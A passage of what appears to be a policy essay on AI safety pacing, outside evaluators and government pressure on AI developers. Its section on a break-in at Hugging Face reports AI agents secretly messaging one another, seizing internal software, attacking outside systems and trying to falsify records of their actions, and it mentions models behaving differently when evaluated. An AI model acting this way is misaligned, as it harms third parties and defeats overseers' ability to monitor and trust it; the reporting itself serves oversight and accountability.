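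Officials could remove some of the antitrust uncertainty without a new law. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This would help companies share test methods, but a joint delay would probably need clearer protection because it is not research. A waiver may be harder to get in Europe. Constantin reports that the European Commission stopped exempting individual agreements in 2004, and that its only safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

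Antitrust law explains why the companies have not signed a pacing agreement, but not why any of them would refuse to slow down, since a company may delay its own model whenever it likes. Companies may also ask Congress for a law that delays everyone, and obeying it would not make them a cartel. How much an antitrust waiver would achieve depends on the companies' incentives. Permission to talk might be enough if each company would slow down once it was confident that the others would too. But in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by racing whatever the others do, they would need permission to sign a contract with penalties for racing, and someone to enforce it.

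### The lead over China

A deal among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, which rarely exceeds six to twelve months, Chinese developers will pull ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* has a similar formula, in which the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead.

The American lead over China is large enough to allow much longer delays than any company has tried. Even if the six-week delay set back the whole American industry by the full six weeks, it used up between 12% and 23% of that lead. If Lifland's estimate of two to three days is right, it used up less than 2%. The argument about China is therefore a weak objection to anything OpenAI and Anthropic have done so far. For a company deciding whether to wait alone, American rivals a few months behind are a more immediate threat than China.

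The argument is far stronger against the slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. No American lead is that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

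Anthropic would rather protect the democracies' lead over China. Chhabra, testifying for the company before the Senate in December 2025, called access to advanced chips the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic has also argued that democracies owe their lead largely to computing power and should not squander it. In the formula, export controls increase the lead and a treaty would reduce the enmity. Either makes room for safety, but controls could also increase the enmity and undo part of the gain.

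A company may lose less of its lead by holding back a finished model than by delaying training. Chinese developers can improve their own models by training them on the answers of American ones, but they can't copy a model this way if nobody outside Anthropic can use it. One of StanislavKrym's readers guesses that American companies worry less about China now that they have made this copying harder.

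Governments have barely begun on Amodei's third step. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, and Amodei praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

### What would settle the point

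The clearest proof that a company will accept safety costs its rivals avoid would be a long delay in training a model, confirmed by outsiders, while a competitor overtook it. The delay would have to last longer than the few months that separate the leading American companies, since a leader might wait for less time than that and still be ahead. The company would also need to have a model ready to train and the computing power to train it. Suppose Google released a much better model in February 2027, Anthropic's customers began to leave, and evaluators confirmed that Anthropic was still holding back its next training run because it had not met its own security standard. It would then be hard to argue that competition always overrides safety commitments.

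OpenAI's conduct before January will also test whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI knows that Anthropic has stopped one large training run. That should make it more willing to slow down if this is an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it should use the six weeks to get ahead. If OpenAI launches its largest training run yet while Anthropic waits, that will count against the hope that the companies only need to trust one another, unless OpenAI can show that its safeguards were ready.

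If Anthropic starts training on schedule in January, its decision will be harder to interpret. It might have met its higher standard or decided not to wait any longer, and outsiders could not tell which unless the company published the standard and let someone else check the result. Clearer evidence of a prisoner's dilemma would be a company that raced even though it knew its rivals were pacing themselves and had good reason to believe them.

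## Can outsiders tell whether a company has done what was asked?

A company can trust its rivals to slow down only if somebody can check that they have. Laws, lawsuits and boycotts also need someone to discover the breach, since both p and R in the condition C < pS + R depend on it. People who trust companies' promises think the companies publish enough for critics to hold them to those promises. Sceptics answer that outsiders see only what a company decides to show them, and supporters of binding law would send in inspectors to check the rest.

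### What an outsider would need to know

An outsider would need at least the information in this table to check whether a company had kept a promise to delay its next model and spend the time on safety.

| Subject | What is public | What a regulator sees | What only insiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Whatever companies announce, such as the pauses of 2026 | In the EU, notice that a model has passed 10²⁵ calculations | When each run starts and stops, and how much computing power it uses |
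| Internal use of unreleased models | Edited accounts in some companies' risk reports | In California, a summary every three months | What the models do each day |
| Test results | The results a company selects for publication | In the EU, a report on each model that reaches the market | Full records, and tests the company left out |
| Incidents | What the company or a victim discloses | Incidents serious enough to trigger a legal duty | Near misses and early warnings |
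| Spending on safety | Occasional figures | Nothing regular | Budgets, and which teams get the computing power |

Spending on safety may be the hardest thing for outsiders to check. Jan Leike's safety team at OpenAI had been short of computing power, but the public learned this only when he resigned and said so.

### Model reports

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a report, often called a system card, on what the model can do and which dangers the company tested for. The company picks the tests and can leave out any result. Some reports have come late or not at all. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. That July xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, and published a report about six weeks later.

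SB 53 has since made it riskier for a large developer to say nothing about a new model. But a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is.

### Scorecards, government testers and auditors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then gives a grade in each area. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable AI. The institute chooses the questions, but companies can decline to answer, and several have not returned the questionnaire. The grades therefore reflect openness as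 well as safety, as do the scores for the White House commitments.

Government testers can see more. Anthropic lets Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its systems continually, and values their knowledge of national security. Officials choose what to test, but only on the models a company gives them, and neither institute can order a developer to hand one over. Officials may also keep their findings secret, since a published weakness could help an attacker. Rost notes that recent models can detect when somebody is evaluating them and behave differently, which is a problem for every tester, even one with full access to a model's weights and training logs.

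Auditors usually answer to the companies they audit, which hire and pay them. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had long hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

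Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would let a government assign evaluators at random in much the same way. But smoke is easier to measure than a model's safety, so a second team of AI auditors might honestly disagree with the first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The accident that prompted many of 2026's pauses and lawsuits is also the best-documented test of what outsiders can find out. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, one of them a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events.

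- In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages through a piece of internal software. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around 26 May.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the same software. The people on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July a second alert revealed that agents had taken control of the software. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing two days later.
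- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day that the two were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

The victim announced the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything, and the public waited another two days to learn whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have triggered a faster response. The leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not know how much the agents were communicating. An honest company can still fail to report a problem because its managers missed it, so outsiders should worry about this as well as concealment.

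Tests of finished models would not have helped. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, lists in its *Updates* a 26 June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents in a test run first seized control of the internal software the same day. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, another group of evaluators, argues that checks shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

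### What METR could see

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

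The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search and gave them nearly 1,200, including some they already had. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Other investigators could use this method to judge how much a company has left out, even without direct access to its computers.

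OpenAI still controlled what they could ask. It chose the period they could examine, which excluded the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It did not let them examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI had investigated properly. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although the private report had more than a hundred. METR stated that the report noted any other important removals.

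The investigators also had too few people to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. But it admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and said this "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is reassuring, but investigators have a reason to be lenient when they depend on companies to invite them.

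If OpenAI had not consented, Hugging Face would still have known that someone had broken in, but outsiders would probably not have learned about the messages, the earlier alerts or the attempts to falsify records for a long time, if ever. California's attorney general could demand documents, but he did not subpoena OpenAI until about ten weeks after the company's announcement.

Anthropic's experience that summer is even more worrying. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had reached the real systems of three organisations. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Spot checks would probably have missed the six runs too. An outsider who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would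 have had to read about 15,000 for a 50% chance.

### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September were to have "employee-like" access to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

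METR has six people in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories.

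Altman had promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The pilot that OpenAI described on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It consists of separate projects, each with access to whatever OpenAI and the evaluator agree it needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

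| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Length | Continuing, by Amodei's promise | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | For METR, much the same as the company's own risk assessors | Set project by project; METR's first project covers one large training run |
| Unfavourable findings | METR may publish them | Apollo Research may publish them |
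| Redactions | Anthropic decides, within agreed categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Apollo's staff will talk to OpenAI's researchers but may not publish what they learn from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

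In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise. He doubts that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is an evaluator. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have done less. Google and Meta, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, took part in a one-month pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risks from AI agents inside the companies, but SpaceXAI did not. The White House Accord commits its signatories to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but by early December none of the three was known to have embedded any.

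### What the evaluators have found

Outside evaluators have already reported flaws in companies' safety work. METR (2026) concluded in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, which they reported in October.

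METR's closer access to Anthropic had its first big test in November. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR could read. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and the company considered it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but outsiders without access to the private version could not have known how close the figure was to two.

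METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This review is an advance on model reports because an outsider used secret company data to disagree publicly with one of the largest developers about an important danger.

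Readers still have to take most of METR's reasoning on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible worry in a race, but rivals and critics cannot tell whether Anthropic removed the right things.

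People also disagree about whether evaluators yet know what to look for. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies rarely make precise claims that somebody could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies first make such claims. Apollo will examine one at OpenAI, that models have not tried to undermine the company's control during internal use. Evaluators can search for counterexamples, but finding none proves little if the models can hide what they did.

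### What happened to bank examiners

The bank examiners whom Amodei cites as a precedent have long worked inside the largest American banks, with a legal right to see their records, yet they have missed a great deal. In 2012 about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none in the office whose traders lost more than $6 billion that year.

Examiners can also become too close to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not seen the trouble coming. Staff described a culture of deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up, and one supervisor had seen colleagues begin to take the banks' side within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, said it fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's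 conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and a court dismissed her lawsuit, but she had secretly recorded colleagues deferring to Goldman.

Regulators try to prevent this by moving examiners between banks and by making senior ones wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. OpenAI's programme also has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Money is less of a problem, since METR does not charge for such assessments and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million.

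Gyges's other objections are that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The second is more serious, because METR can hire more people but cannot give itself legal powers. Anthropic says that by 15 December it will propose ways for governments to support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Legal powers would not be enough if the regulator hesitated to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 warnings outstanding against it.

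### Access that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether companies' public accounts match what happens inside them, which a year-long study could test. Evaluators whom the company could not dismiss would choose their own samples from its records of training, testing and internal use, and compare them with what the company had told regulators and the public. If they found no serious incident or broken commitment that the company had left out, people who trust companies' promises would have much stronger evidence than they do now. Several omissions at a company with a good reputation would support the sceptics.

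The evaluators would need to choose their own questions, which METR could not do at OpenAI in July. They would also need to search whole sets of records for rare events, preferably with an AI system from a different developer. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator who had read the full version, would have to decide what to redact. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of incidents in which agents defy their developers, and to investigate the worst ones more deeply. The evaluators could then check those logs against their own findings.

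A promise to slow down should be easier to verify than a promise to be careful. A leading training run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which know how many it is using. These suppliers may not know whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so evaluators would also need Anthropic's own record of which jobs ran on them. With that record, evaluators could have checked in a few days whether the pretraining run that Anthropic postponed in November had in fact not begun.

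## Do those who could compel the companies want safety?

Proving that a company broke a safety rule achieves little if the government does not want to enforce it. Supporters of binding law expect governments to use their power over the largest developers to make AI safer. Sceptics expect governments to want faster AI development and better weapons, or to end up serving the companies. In 2026 the American government put some of the heaviest pressure yet on a leading developer when it tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its models.

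### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for the department, which could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

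That autumn the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei explained why in emails, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

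Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers report the results of their safety tests, so a president can use it for or against safety limits.

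Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive it, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### The government's case

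Hegseth argued that elected leaders should decide what the armed forces may do within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On this view, the dispute was about who decides. Many people who want these limits might still prefer that Congress set them, since a chief executive can abandon them as freely as he adopted them.

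The department also had practical worries. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the January mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might one day disable its software.

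Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the use of Claude in that operation. But a military that wants current AI has to keep installing new versions, and because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, a military that uses Claude depends on the company. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

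These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but not to force a company that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude in its payroll office. The department's conduct also makes its fear harder to believe. Hegseth announced the designation before Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

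### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
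| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Effect | The government may not enforce the wider bans on agencies and contractors | The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |
| Next step | An appeal was pending in October | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She stressed that the department could still choose another supplier. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble. In his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

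Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate and deceptive sabotage, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects that the majority treats an open contractual limit like a hidden attack.

The Washington case is not over. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because since 2018 that court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. In September it planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

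### What the dispute implies

Anthropic kept its limits although it expected the full set of bans to cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The court in San Francisco suspended most of the bans within a month, so the company never lost that much, but it could not have known this when it refused. This is some of the best evidence that a developer will accept a large cost for a principle. It also suggests that the companies would be hard to steer, because the independence that let Anthropic refuse this demand would also let it refuse a demand for more safety.

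The pressure worked better on Anthropic's rivals. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that other developers accepted "all lawful use" terms. As with Project Maven, the Pentagon could get most of what it wanted from a competitor.

The dispute also matters for the agency that Amodei now wants, which could block a training run or a release. The $200 million contract equals about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its present pace, so the government would have had a far stronger threat if it could have held up the company's next model. This is why Anthropic's June proposal included limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court first. But every safeguard that protects an honest company from a vindictive official also gives a careless one more time to release a dangerous model. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting the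 agency impose a short halt immediately and requiring a judge's approval for a longer one.

### The administration's view of a slowdown

Trump regards losing the AI race to China as the greater danger. He answered the September calls for pacing with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Kamala Harris, whom he defeated in 2024, called for federal oversight and international agreements, so policy might have been very different had she won.

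The government also has an economic reason to avoid a slowdown. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes AI as one of the few reliable sources of economic growth that year and reports that markets worldwide dipped after the companies endorsed a possible pause. A president who ordered a pause could expect voters to blame him for the damage to jobs and pensions.

Trump's main executive orders on AI follow the same priority.

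- In January 2025 he revoked Biden's order, including its duty to report safety tests, and made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy.
- In July 2025 he told agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral, which was an earlier use of government purchasing to shape what models do.
- In December 2025 he ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws.
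- In June 2026 he issued an order on advanced AI that left testing voluntary.

The administration has taken some steps on safety, but all of them leave the companies free to set their own pace. It has kept a federal centre that tests models, got the companies to agree to the White House Accord, and agreed with China to share information on dangers.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

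Trump's December order bypassed Congress. It set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most and slow the country down. That worry is reasonable in principle, but the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are much alike and exempt small developers from their main duties.

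The federal government has so far failed to stop the states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 is still in force, and New York and Illinois completed their own laws after Trump signed the order.

Preemption does not have to weaken safety. A federal law that replaced the state laws with stricter duties would bind every developer equally and could create a national agency, which no state can do. OpenAI's June blueprint, by contrast, would make today's state rules federal and leave any improvements to Congress.

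### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies spend little on federal lobbying for their size. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Anthropic spent more than four times as much as in 2024, but its 2025 total equals only 23 minutes of its present revenue. These figures cover lobbying on every subject, and much of Meta's spending probably had nothing to do with AI safety.

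Campaign money is larger. A super PAC is a group that may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The table shows the main AI groups at the start of the 2026 campaign.

| Group | Main funders | Money by early 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | $125 million raised or promised, by its own account | One light national standard in place of state laws |
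| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million planned | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic, with a goal of $50–75 million | Candidates in both parties who support AI safeguards |

The industry groups therefore started with about $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. Anthropic now takes in roughly that much each day, so either side could have spent far more. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but he helps run the company and now publicly supports shared limits on AI. The largest known donor on the safety side, Anthropic, is one of the companies that the rules would govern, so the conflict is not simply industry against safety.

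### How SB 1047 failed

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a legislature passing a strong safety bill over the opposition of most of the industry. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for yearly outside audits. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a $1 billion training run, that is $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

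OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did some academics and Democratic members of Congress. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators accepted many of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when a small model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Nobody can tell how much the industry's opposition influenced him. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also applies to the largest models, so his stated objection cannot be the whole explanation. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits and most of its penalty, and the industry resisted it less.

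### Later deadlines in Europe

The EU has delayed part of its AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. AI built into products such as machinery would have until August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states agreed to the delay in May 2026.

Industry had asked for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, called for a two-year pause. Technology companies and their associations also declare spending about €151 million a year on EU lobbying, a third more than in 2023. However, the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, so some delay was sensible regardless of who wanted it.

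The delay mostly helps businesses that use AI in sensitive decisions. The duties on providers of the most capable models took effect as planned, as did the Commission's power to fine them. Lobbying therefore delayed some of the Act, but not the part that matters most for the largest developers.

### Do the companies ask for rules in order to shape them?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and design it for their own benefit. David Sacks accuses the AI companies of this kind of regulatory capture. Olson reports that he and the investor Bill Gurley say a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve those developers' lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, believes that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long run.

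OpenAI's record gives the critics some support. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. The next year, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules belonged in federal law. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A company that favours regulation in general but opposes each demanding version of it gains a reputation for responsibility without having to change much. But OpenAI's views may also have changed, and its objection to state rules was defensible.

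Anthropic fits the charge less well. It accepted SB 1047 when most of its rivals wanted a veto. Its June 2026 proposal would exempt start-ups, whereas a company trying to shut out newcomers would want to burden them. It also proposed penalties that rise with revenue, which would cost it more as it grows. But Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047 before accepting it, and SB 53, which it also backed, mostly requires what it already did. Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to explain by self-interest because the bill would have covered his own company, though it would also have slowed competitors that were then ahead.

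The critics have interests too. Nvidia and Microsoft favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Olson notes that a slowdown could bring restrictions on the Chinese open models many American businesses use. Nvidia also sells chips to all the competing AI developers. Questions about motive therefore discredit both sides about equally and do not help a legislator decide how to vote. Asking whom each provision would burden is more useful. A rule that exempts small companies and makes the leading company wait is poor evidence of regulatory capture. Stopping states from adding duties deserves more suspicion, because it benefits every large developer.

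### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. An analysis in the newsletter Transformer, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. This is evidence that the industry can't always buy the result it wants. But AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the safety groups' money may have contributed little to their candidates' success.

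The new Congress first meets in January 2027 and has not yet proposed anything as a body. Members could reintroduce the unfinished bills, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, the whistleblower bill, and the safety bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had tried to bring to a vote. A strong law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, which Democrats alone do not have.

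They can still investigate the companies without him, because the majority party chairs the committees, which can demand documents and summon executives to testify. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In the condition C < pS + R, hearings would raise p and could raise R through bad publicity, but S, which the state laws set, would stay small.

### What would settle the point

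The best evidence that governments can and will compel safety would be if one passed a demanding law that the largest developers opposed, then enforced it against one of them. Suppose Congress let an agency block releases, the agency blocked a model from a company on good terms with the president, and a court upheld the decision based on evidence that the model was dangerous. That would be hard to explain as either industry capture or political revenge. The evidence would be even stronger if a president of the other party kept the system.

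California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not yet meet this standard, because the state has not won. An earlier test may come from the European Commission, which can now fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies. If the Commission ordered an American developer to fix a serious danger despite that threat, and the developer did so, sceptics would have to concede that at least one government wanted safety and could get it.

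If the new Congress overrides state laws and puts nothing stronger in their place, that would support the sceptics' view. So would a final ruling that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier for openly refusing dangerous uses, especially if other developers then removed similar limits to protect their contracts.
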